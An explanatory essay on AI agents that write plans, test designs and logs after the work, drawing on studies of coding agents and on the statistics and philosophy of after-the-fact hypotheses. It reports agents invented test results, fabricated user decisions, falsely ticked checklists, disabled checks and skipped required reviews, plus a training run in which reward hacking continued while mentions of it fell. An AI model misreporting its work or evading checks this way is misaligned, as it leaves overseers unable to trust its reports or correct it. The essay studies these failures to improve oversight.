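# When AI agents write plans, test designs and logs after the work, and what that does to oversight

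## What is a backfilled record, and why do overseers rely on process records?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running code and editing files. People now give agents software projects, data analyses and whole experiments, and they usually want process records along with the work product. The work product is the result the task was meant to produce, such as the changed code or the finished analysis. Process records are documents that describe how the agent planned, tested or did the work, such as a plan, a test design, a note of the decisions taken or a log.

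A backfilled record is a process record that the agent should have written before or during an event but wrote afterwards, without saying so in the record. The clearest example is a plan written after the experiment. Every sentence in it may be accurate, but a reader will wrongly assume that the agent wrote it before the experiment.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that makes it an agent by passing it instructions, carrying out the tool calls it requests and returning the results. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, also calls this a "transcript" or "trace" and distinguishes it from the outcome. A booking agent may finish with a message confirming the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The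 harness usually writes the log of the run, while the model writes the plan and the closing summary. A reader can therefore check the plan and the summary against a record that the agent did not write, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out.

### Why overseers read the documents

Few overseers make that check. An overseer is whoever decides whether to accept the work, a person or sometimes another model, and trajectories have become too long for a person to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run available to the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent was asked to turn a research brief into a machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents for parts of the job. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write),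 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Even shorter runs are hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which people reading a detailed display of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

Some products are designed so that users don't have to read the log. Google's (2025) announcement of Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, has a section headed "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Google said that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, so its agents produce task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings for users to check.

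For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent work. When they reviewed the result, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. "I just look at the plan," one of them said. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company and most delegated small tasks, so the interviews show that this habit exists but not how common it is. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note that agents also depend on records of earlier sessions when they resume a job in a new one, so a wrong entry can pass from one agent to the next.

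Overseers rely on process records because the finished product often does not show how the agent made it. In software, a commit (a saved set of changes to the code) shows what changed, but Kainan and Hershman (2026) observe in *Agentic process evidence* that it does not show which session, model or tools produced the change. A reviewer who doubts a human colleague's commit can ask the colleague, but once an agent's session ends there is nobody to ask. The problem is worse in research, because a number means little without the rule that produced it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that changes an evaluation criterion partway through and so alters the conclusion. For their benchmark, they built software containing substitutions, such as a scoring rule that used a looser measure of similarity instead of exact matching, and kept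 only those that left every existing test passing.

Two experiments measured how much records help. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three language models to name the fault that a coding agent had been working on. Given only the final code, the models succeeded in at most 17% of runs. Given the harness's record, they succeeded in 91%, 74% and 81%. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model judge whether papers from automated research systems contained methodological flaws. Its accuracy was 51% from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code. Overseers therefore have good reason to want process records, and legislators have begun to require operators to keep them. But both experiments used records that software saved during the work, so they provide no evidence that a plan an agent wrote at the end would also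 help.

### A test at 10:00 and a plan at 10:40

Suppose an agent has prepared a caching change for a company's web service, so that the service will keep copies of frequently requested answers instead of working them out each time. Under its instructions, the agent must first write a plan with a pass criterion, meaning the result that will count as success, then test whether the change speeds up the service, and finally log the run.

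The agent skips the plan. At 10:00 it runs the test and collects five measures: average response time, response time of the slowest one percent of requests, requests handled per second, processor load and error rate. The slowest requests now finish sooner, but the other four measures hardly change. At 10:40 the agent writes the plan. It states that the purpose of the test is to find out whether caching shortens the slowest requests, and it sets an improvement on that measure as the pass criterion. It adds a log and saves everything in one folder, in a single commit.

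The agent set the criterion after seeing the number that would meet it, so the change could not have failed the test. But an overseer who sees only the finished folder finds a plan, a criterion, a result that meets it and a log consistent with all three. They would naturally believe that the agent chose its measure before it had any numbers and that the change could have failed. The other four measures would look like background, and most overseers would approve the change. The gain on slow requests may still be real, but the folder makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

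Luo and colleagues documented something close to this in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system's internal mechanism for choosing which experiments to report had access to scores on the test data, and it favoured experiments that scored well there even when their training or validation results were weak. The finding concerns which results a system selects, not when it writes its plan, but a reader of the system's paper, like the reader of the folder, sees the selected result and no sign of the alternatives.

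### Content, completeness and order

Anyone who relies on a process record accepts three claims about it. The content claim is that its statements are true. The completeness claim is that it leaves out nothing that would change the reader's judgment. The order claim is that one thing came before another, for example that the agent wrote the plan before the test, or that it logged each step as it happened. Agents and harnesses seldom state the order claim, but the word "plan" at the top of a page is enough to imply it.

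These claims can fail separately, so checking one does not settle the others. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) observes that a record can be intact but false, or securely dated but missing an event that somebody suppressed, and builds a longer list of such claims on that observation. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported statement in the content of 37% of the 435 agent reports they checked.

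A record can be incomplete even if everything in it is true. Dai and colleagues describe a case in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. Ordinary summaries leave out far more, mostly just because they are summaries. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions and its final report made a median of four claims. On average, the report referred to about one action in eleven.

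Backfilling breaks the order claim by definition, and it tends to damage the other two. The plan written at 10:40 omits the four measures that did not move, because by then they were no longer interesting. A plan written at 9:50 would probably have listed some of them. The sentence "The purpose of this test is to shorten the slowest requests" also describes an intention that the agent may not have had at 9:50. An agent that writes its log at the end may be working from a condensed version of the session, because models can hold only so much text at once and, on long jobs, the harness condenses earlier parts to make room. This happened eight times in the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined.

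### Five ways to write something down late

Some late writing is proper, such as openly updating a plan as work proceeds. For example, an agent plans at 9:50 to run the caching test for ten minutes. At 9:55 it adds a timestamped line extending the test to thirty minutes because traffic is light, and it leaves the original line in place. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a file format that works this way, with "Plan v1" and "Plan v2 (revised)" side by side. Dai and colleagues followed the same practice in their research, registering their procedures and predictions in advance and recording every later change in a dated entry before the run it affected.

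A late entry, which is a record written afterwards and openly labelled with who added it, when and why, is also legitimate. At 10:40 the agent could have written, "Added by the agent after the test. No plan existed when the test ran." An overseer who reads that line knows where the measure came from and can ask for a fresh test. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, recommend logs that software can only add to, so that a correction appears beside the faulty statement and both can still be inspected.

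Without the label, the same text becomes an unlabelled reconstruction from memory. The 10:40 plan is one if it carries no date. So is a log that the agent writes all at once at the end of the run, with a line for each step, as though it had been taking notes throughout. Much of such a log may be right, but some evidence suggests that its errors would make the work look closer to the plan than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and closing reports in 2,327 sessions and found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Those reports were ordinary end-of-task summaries that nobody would mistake for running notes, so the evidence is indirect, but an agent reconstructing a log from the same memory seems likely to make the same mistake.

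Backdating goes further than backfilling by giving the record an earlier date or time than when the agent wrote it. If the agent heads its 10:40 plan "09:45", it explicitly states a false order of events that backfilling alone would only imply. This takes no skill, because the agent can type any date or time into a document.

Finally, an agent may produce a record of something that never happened. In one session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, the agent reported "All tests pass," but the log contains only file reads and text searches over the test files, with no command that would run a test. In *Antigravity bug*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes a more elaborate case in which the agent delivered a walkthrough document with line-by-line test output although no real test had run. This is only one user's account, but it concerns the same kind of document that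 Google had offered as the alternative to reading logs.

An unlabelled, backdated or invented record can give an overseer the same wrong belief whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. An agent may notice at 10:40 that the instructions call for a plan file, find none in the folder, and write one. It may have no access to a clock and fill in a plausible time. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that their research systems misused metrics deliberately, yet the systems sometimes replaced the metric a user had specified with another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that the unsupported claims in their sample describe a state "the agent may well have believed it reached". Motive still matters for deciding how to train or correct the agent.

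### Hashes and timestamps

Hashes and digital signatures are commonly used to secure records against late or altered writing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even a comma in the file changes the hash. Someone who kept the hash of a plan can compute it again a month later to check whether the plan is still the same. This makes the plan tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected but are not prevented. A matching hash is not evidence that the plan was true or complete when the agent wrote it. Kainan and Hershman stress a similar limit of digital signatures, which show who produced a file and that the file is intact, but not that its contents are correct.

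A timestamp is a date and time attached to a record, and how far it can be trusted depends on who attaches it. Brömme describes the time that a record gives for itself as only "locally asserted". A date from an outside service that receives the file's hash is more reliable, but Brömme explains in an earlier paper, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), that it shows only that the file existed by then. If the agent in the example sends off the hash of its plan at 10:41, the overseer can be confident that the plan existed by 10:41. To support the claim that the plan came first, the outside timestamp would have to be earlier than 10:00, when the test began.

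## How often do agents document steps they skipped, and why?

To count backfilled records directly, a researcher would have to compare when an agent wrote each plan, test design or log with when it did the work. As of December 2026, no study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead counted steps that agents skipped and false statements that agents made about their work, mostly in software projects. These counts don't measure when agents wrote their records, but they are relevant to backfilling because an agent that skipped a plan or a check, and still has to give its overseer a record of it, must admit the gap, write the record late or invent it.

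### False reports in real coding sessions

The largest count dates from August 2026, when researchers analysed 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the researchers' own use of agents. Using real sessions avoids a weakness of most research on misbehaving agents, which relies on staged scenarios that a model may recognise as tests.

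The researchers looked for what they called overselling, where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the trajectory supports. They also looked for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or switching off a failing test.

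A language model judged the sessions against written rules. To check for overselling, it collected the agent's statements about the state of its work, including those in commit messages, documentation and ticked checklists, and searched the trajectory for evidence. If the agent wrote that the tests passed but the trajectory contained no test run, the statement counted as unsupported, even if the tests would have passed. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, and a later correction did not cancel an earlier false statement.

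Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted the rules from descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the rules on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read some of those judged severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. For each severe case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best argument it could for the agent's innocence and decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

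It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. Under the rules, flagrant conduct included invented test results, ticks beside checks that never ran and accounts of steps that never happened. The 1.8% therefore includes invented process records, but it also includes other false claims, and the proportion of each is unknown. Yang and colleagues' figure for agents' reports is much higher, at 37%, but it is not limited to severe cases.

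The 1.8% figure may be too low. The researchers designed their checks mainly to remove false alarms among the severe cases, so missed cases are probably the larger error. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements, because a judge must read the whole trajectory to confirm that a required step never happened. And in many sessions the user required no review or monitoring, so the agent had nothing to evade. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review. If so, the overall rate is low partly because most users set few such rules.

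The study cannot show which models behave worst, because each model's sessions covered different tasks, which were not assigned at random. A model that people trust with long, difficult jobs has more opportunities to overstate its work than one they use for small edits. A fair comparison would require running every model on the same tasks.

### Sixteen empty answers

One session in the study contains a detailed record of events that never happened. The user had started a planning workflow in which the agent was supposed to interview the user about a software product and write the answers into a decisions file, which other agents would later treat as settled. The agent asked its questions through a broken tool. All sixteen times, the tool returned a message that the user had answered, but the message contained no answer.

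The agent did not mention the problem. In its reasoning after each empty result, it named a specific option that the user had supposedly picked, such as "Keep both versions" or "Existing footer", and it repeated the choice back as the user's decision. It wrote the choices into the file under the heading "Implementation Decisions", committed the file and presented a summary that listed a dozen product decisions. The user was confused and asked why no questions had appeared and where the answers came from. The agent then wrote, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself," and called the committed file invalid.

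The incident did little harm because the commit changed only documentation on a separate branch and was undone after the user objected. The researchers still rated the case severe. They rejected the explanation that the agent had merely misunderstood the tool, because an empty answer gives no basis for sixteen specific choices.

The agent invented the record in the decisions file rather than backfilling it. It wrote the file at the proper point in the workflow, so a trusted timestamp would have been correct and given no warning. The sixteen empty results were visible in the trajectory, but a later agent that received only the file could not have found them.

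Other sessions come closer to backfilling. Some agents wrote execution logs that the user had reserved for independent agents. In another case, a coordinating agent noticed that a sub-agent had failed, made the changes itself and then marked the work as a success, which the workflow did not allow. The judge's rules list backfilling a record to get past a check as one form of monitor evasion, but the 1.9% figure combines all forms, so the frequency of backfilling alone is unknown.

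### Required steps in benchmarks

Benchmarks can impose the same process on every agent, which makes skipped steps easier to count. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, including recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on turning design pictures into working web and Android applications. For web applications, agents had instructions to study a screenshot, a file describing the page's structure and a written description before coding each page. They then had to audit the page by rereading the description, going through the structure file, reopening the screenshot and searching their own code for every named element.

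The audit was absent from 73.0% of trajectories. In 44.5% there was no sign that the agent had looked at a screenshot, and in 20.9% there was no sign that it had read a structure file. Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, accepts images, so inability does not explain why 71.1% of its trajectories never opened one. The figure for the rival harnesses Claude Code and Cursor was 21.8%.

Guo and colleagues found incomplete verification in 27.2% of trajectories. Outright false claims were much rarer, with agents reporting a failed check as passed in 8.3% of trajectories. In one run, the agent wrote a script to test a job-board application. The script stopped because a download program it needed was unavailable, but the agent's closing message reported successful login and page checks.

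Guo and colleagues did not count how many of the agents that skipped the audit later claimed to have done it, which is the number an overseer would most want. They also do not explain how they classified the trajectories, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the wide gap between 73.0% and 8.3%. Apparently, most agents that skip a step do not then make a plainly false claim that a check passed, but an overseer who assumes a step was done because the agent did not report skipping it will still be wrong most of the time.

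*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with more elaborate procedures. The tasks are based on interviews with programmers about their recent work and on anonymised summaries of real use. Many have numbered steps and points where the agent must stop and wait for approval. One language model plays the user, and another, GPT-5.4, reviews the full trajectory.

In an example report on 32 trajectories, at least 15 reviews describe agents that skipped or merged steps, made edits or ran tests before the user had approved them, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. At least ten reviews describe failures in required verification. Some of these agents claimed all checks had passed when some had failed. Others ran narrower tests than the user had requested or exceeded a limit on retries, so the count covers more than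 false claims. In one trajectory, the agent reported a bug fix that did not appear in the final code.

All 32 trajectories come from a single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which attempted 16 scenarios twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. It ranked twelfth overall among the benchmark's 17 combinations of model and harness. It scored 52 out of 100 for following instructions, while the best combination scored 75. The counts therefore describe a weaker agent working under a strict procedure, and the strongest agents probably skip fewer steps.

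The *AgentLens* reviews still come closest to measuring the order in which agents carried out steps. The reviewer had the whole trajectory, so it could see when an agent edited code before the user had approved its plan, even though approval was meant to come first. But Podivilov and colleagues did not record whether the agent later produced a plan that concealed this.

### Instructions that leave no trace

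*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents follow instructions in real software projects. Many projects keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which agents load at the start of each session. The researchers collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits that agents had made in the same projects. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a small program for each instruction to test whether a commit complied with it.

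On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%, so few instructions were near that average.

These figures are rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so each of those could only score 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the test programs by hand and judged only 71.3% to be correct. Among the categories with a reasonable number of cases, instructions about the development process had the lowest mean, 34.0%, but that figure is based on 50 instructions. The difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence.

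The instructions that could not be checked from the finished files matter more for the study of process records. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that scans code for common errors), but nothing in the finished files shows whether the agent obeyed it. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions, but only 2.9% of those a reader could check from the files. The 59.8% figure therefore mostly describes rules about the product. For a step such as running the linter, an overseer has to trust the agent's account or look at the trajectory.

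### One researcher's checklists

Some of the most detailed observations come from one user, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes his work, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt often gave the models large, loosely specified tasks and let them run alone for long periods, and he warns that this probably makes the problems more common than in ordinary use.

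On such tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It often reported long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned the missing parts only in passing or not at all. In one case, the agent wrote a plan to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks and to test the result. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

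Greenblatt tried to solve the problem with an exit checklist that required the agent to confirm it had followed all its instructions. This helped somewhat, but the agent would fix a few of the problems it found and then rush through the remaining items. Greenblatt then had the harness let the agent stop only after it wrote a fixed sentence declaring that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it was false. It also gave excuses for stopping, such as nonexistent time limits. Better results required a separate reviewing agent and a planning agent that issued new tasks for missing work, although the worker's own account could mislead the reviewers.

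Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. The essay covers one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, so it cannot establish how often this happens. But it does describe how an agent behaves when the harness requires a written declaration before the agent can finish, which the larger studies do not measure.

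*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a similar story third-hand. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells of a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report and said it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. Others cannot examine a trajectory to check the anecdote, but it illustrates how counting opened files can refute a detailed report.

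### Do agents learn to look finished?

One explanation is the way models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot tell whether a step took place, a convincing account of it may score as well as doing it. Greenblatt guesses that this happened on tasks that are hard to check, where training would have rewarded leaving out the parts most likely to fail visibly and not mentioning them.

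Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who graded answers favoured long ones because they looked thorough. Developers then pushed models to be concise, he said, and sometimes went so far that the models quietly did less than users had asked. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chip maker AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise, which is consistent with Singhal's account. These accounts are plausible, but none of them is an experiment, and the Anthropic incident is more about how much work the model did than how it reported that work.

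Google has published a case that is closer to an experiment, though it began by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

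These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the hacking itself did not decline. Features of the model's solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the hack or by not mentioning it, and this model mentioned its hacks less often.

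This is the only experimental support for any of the explanations, and it is indirect. The run penalized a model for honestly mentioning hacking in its reasoning, which, unlike a plan or log, isn't written for an overseer. The result supports the general claim that grading what a model writes can change what it admits without improving what it does. The run did not test whether rewarding a model just for having a plan would lead it to write one after the work.

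Some of the benchmark results fit the same explanation. Guo and colleagues examined runs in which the task prescribed a particular web framework, the ready-made code on which a site is built. The two models they tested used the right framework in 88.3% of those runs, while agents across the benchmark mostly skipped the audit. A grader can tell from the finished code which framework was used, but not whether the audit was done. However, the agents may simply have skipped the audit to save effort, since it takes work on every page, while choosing a framework takes a single decision.

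*AgentLens* also compares two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The reviews credited GPT-5.5 with following the visible protocol more closely, such as message formats, step boundaries and waiting for confirmation. But they also criticised it more often for weak verification, including marking a task as done without having reproduced the failure it was supposed to fix. This suggests that an overseer who judged the two models by how closely they followed the visible protocol would have preferred the one with the weaker checks.

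### Do they lose track of what they did?

A more innocent explanation is that the agent may have lost an instruction or the details of its own work when the harness condensed a long run to fit the model's context (the text it can hold at once).

Greenblatt's observations show some connection between stopping early and the length of the context. Opus 4.5, which could hold 200,000 tokens, often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room. Opus 4.6 could hold a million and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suspects the models learned to finish before the limit, perhaps because running out of context had led to failure in training. Forgetting doesn't easily explain why the agent, when Greenblatt asked directly whether it had completed its instructions, typically answered at once that it had not.

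A long memory gap can't explain the invented answers in the sixteen-answers case either, because the agent supplied each missing answer immediately after the empty result. In another session from the August study, the agent noted in its reasoning that the user had explicitly requested a workflow and that it should follow it. It then decided, "This is a small, well-defined fix that doesn't need the full workflow machinery."

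Lost context may still explain many errors in logs that an agent reconstructs at the end of a long run. None of the studies here tested this, which would require giving agents the same task and reporting duties while varying how much of the run remained in context.

### Steps that seem pointless or turn out to be impossible

The agent that dismissed the workflow had a reason for doing so, and the August study found similar reasoning in many severe cases of monitor evasion. Before disabling a check, agents often called the decision pragmatic or expedient, especially when they considered the change minor. They also often claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their work, but seldom checked. People skip procedures for the same reasons. This becomes a problem for an overseer when the agent doesn't disclose that judgment and the final record looks as though the full procedure was followed.

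In other cases the agent could not complete the step. The question tool returned no answers, and the job-board script lacked a program it needed. Nolan reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. In all these situations the agent could have reported honestly simply by stating that the tool had failed or that the code was missing.

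These explanations are based on trajectories, not experiments. A blocked tool explains why an agent skipped a step, but not why it concealed the omission. An agent's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence about its behaviour. In the Google run, for example, training changed what the model mentioned while the hacking continued.

### Do agents copy human habits?

Models first learn from human writing, which includes records that people tidied up after the work. A finished design document rarely shows when its author wrote each part, so a model that has read many of them could learn what a good plan looks like without learning that the plan should come first. On this view, an agent adds a missing plan at the end to complete a familiar set of documents.

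None of the studies tests this idea, but one result from the Google run is consistent with it. The model already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start, before the penalty could have had much effect. These omissions must have had an earlier cause, which could have been previous training just as well as human text.

A direct test would compare versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that require a plan file. If models learn from human writing to write plans after the work, the earlier version should do it too. If grading creates the habit, late plans should become more common during training, particularly where the grader checks only that the file exists. The data would be easy to collect, because a harness can record when an agent creates the plan file and when it first runs a test.

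## What does a reader lose when the plan is written after the result?

Suppose the agent in the caching example had written its pass criterion at 9:50, before the test. If the slowest requests had then taken as long as before, the change would have failed, regardless of the other four measures. At 10:40, after the test, the agent could have chosen whichever measure had improved. The words and the measurements are the same in both cases, but if caching did nothing, an agent writing after the test could have reported a success much more easily.

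Most of the work on this problem comes from statistics and the philosophy of science, and concerns human scientists who write their hypotheses after seeing the results. The arguments apply fairly directly to an agent's plan, though they are not measurements of how agents behave. Tests and logs written after the work go wrong in other ways.

### HARKing and its costs

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". HARKing means presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it before seeing them. An agent that labels its 10:40 plan as a late entry is not HARKing, because it isn't pretending that the plan came before the result.

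Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, adds that the practice can also involve hiding a hypothesis that the researcher held beforehand. If the agent ran the test hoping for a better average response time, it has hidden that aim as well as inventing the one in its late plan.

Kerr listed twelve harms of HARKing. Several affect how far readers can trust the hypothesis. HARKing can turn a false positive, a chance result that looks like a real effect, into theory that is hard to get rid of. It produces hypotheses that the data in hand could not have contradicted, disguises after-the-fact explanations as predictions, and lets researchers use statistical tests that only a prior prediction would justify. Readers also don't learn what failed, and they are less likely to think of other explanations. Kerr expected researchers to build narrow new theories around single results and keep old ones that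 were too vague to refute. The remaining harms are to the scientific community. HARKing gives students a false picture of research, encourages researchers to fudge in other ways, makes them less receptive to chance discoveries, and breaches their duty to report honestly.

Kerr suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but called this a complex question for research and debate. An overseer deciding whether to approve a caching change can ignore the effects on theory and teaching, but the false positives and unreported failures matter a great deal.

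### How much weaker is the evidence?

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes of this kind, each on a single measure that it fixed in advance, and one in ten of the changes really helps. Suppose also that the test detects a real improvement 80% of the time (its power) and reports an improvement where there is none 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). Of the 100 changes that help, 80 pass. Of the 900 that don't, 45 pass by chance. So 80 of the 125 changes that pass, or 64%, really help.

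Next, suppose each agent tries ten measures, picks one that improved and writes the plan around it. When a change is useless, each measure has a 95% chance of correctly showing no improvement. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a false improvement is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The 900 useless changes now yield about 361 successes instead of 45. Even if the agents find all 100 real improvements, only 100 of the 461 successes, or about 22%, are real.

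| Measures to choose from | Chance that a useless change "succeeds" | Share of successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |

The row for five measures matches the caching example. The lower three rows are based on two assumptions that favor the agent: that it never misses a real improvement, and that a success counts as real whenever the change helps at all, even if the measure named in the plan moved only by chance.

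Assuming that the ten measures are independent makes the late plan look worse than it is. Average response time and the response time of the slowest one percent come from the same requests, so a quiet spell on the network would improve both. If all ten measures always moved together, they would act as one measure and the false-positive rate would return to 5%. If they only tend to improve together, the rate is between 5% and 40%. The results also depend on the assumption that one in ten changes helps. If half of all such changes helped, 94% of successes would be real under a fixed plan, compared with 71% when the measure is chosen from ten after the result.

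This calculation doesn't depend on when the plan was written. An agent that measured only the slowest requests would have the same chance of a false positive whether it wrote its plan before or after the test, because it had only one result to report. The harm comes from choosing among results, and a plan written afterwards hides that choice. An overseer who knew that the agent had tried ten measures could compensate by dividing the 5% threshold by ten for each measure (the Bonferroni correction). This would bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%, although the test would miss more real improvements. A reader of the backfilled plan can't make this correction without knowing how many measures the agent tried.

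Honest agents also lose credibility if the overseer can't tell their plans from ones written after the result. Suppose one agent in five chooses its measure from ten after seeing the results, while the rest fix theirs in advance. That fifth of the agents then reports almost half of all successes, and the share of successes that are real falls to 44%.

### Is the problem the date, or how the agent used the data?

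Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a result if it was built to fit that result, and predicts the result if it was not. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis credible, regardless of when it was proposed.

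Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, defend a limited form of predictivism. They warn that accommodation risks overfitting, which means matching accidental noise in the data as well as the real pattern. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's successful prediction gives no extra reason to believe it.

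Nor does the order matter if a reader can score the two theories directly. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here L(M) is the version of model M that fits the data best, and k is the number of parameters the modeller can adjust. The subtraction penalises flexible models because they fit noise more easily. But a reader who doesn't know what the theories are, or how Penny and Annie built them, can't make this comparison. For that reader, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she did not overfit. Similarly, an overseer who has only the finished folder can read the pass criterion but doesn't know how much freedom the agent had in choosing it.

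The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes John Worrall's view that how strongly data support a theory depends on how scientists used the data to build it, not on when the data became known. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This motion follows naturally from the idea that the earth and the other planets orbit the sun, whereas Ptolemy's earth-centred system needed extra circles to reproduce it. For Worrall, the old observation therefore supports Copernicus. Data give weaker support when scientists use them to set a value that the theory leaves open. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits, but the calculation assumes that light is a wave, so it can't establish that light is one.

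In the 10:40 plan, the agent started from the general claim that caching speeds up the service and used the results to choose what to measure. The data then support the specific claim about slow requests only if there is separate reason to think that caching helps at all. In his later work, Worrall asks whether anyone needed the data to build the theory, even if they did use it. If the company's written targets already listed the slowest requests as the measure, the agent could have chosen it without the results. On Worrall's view, the results would then support the claim as well as if the agent had written the plan before the test.

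Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, rejects a general rule against using the same data both to find a hypothesis and to support it. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she instead requires severity, meaning that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and would probably not fit it so well if it were false. Mayo became convinced that double use could be harmless when somebody dented her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one with silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him, but the wrong car was unlikely to match so well.

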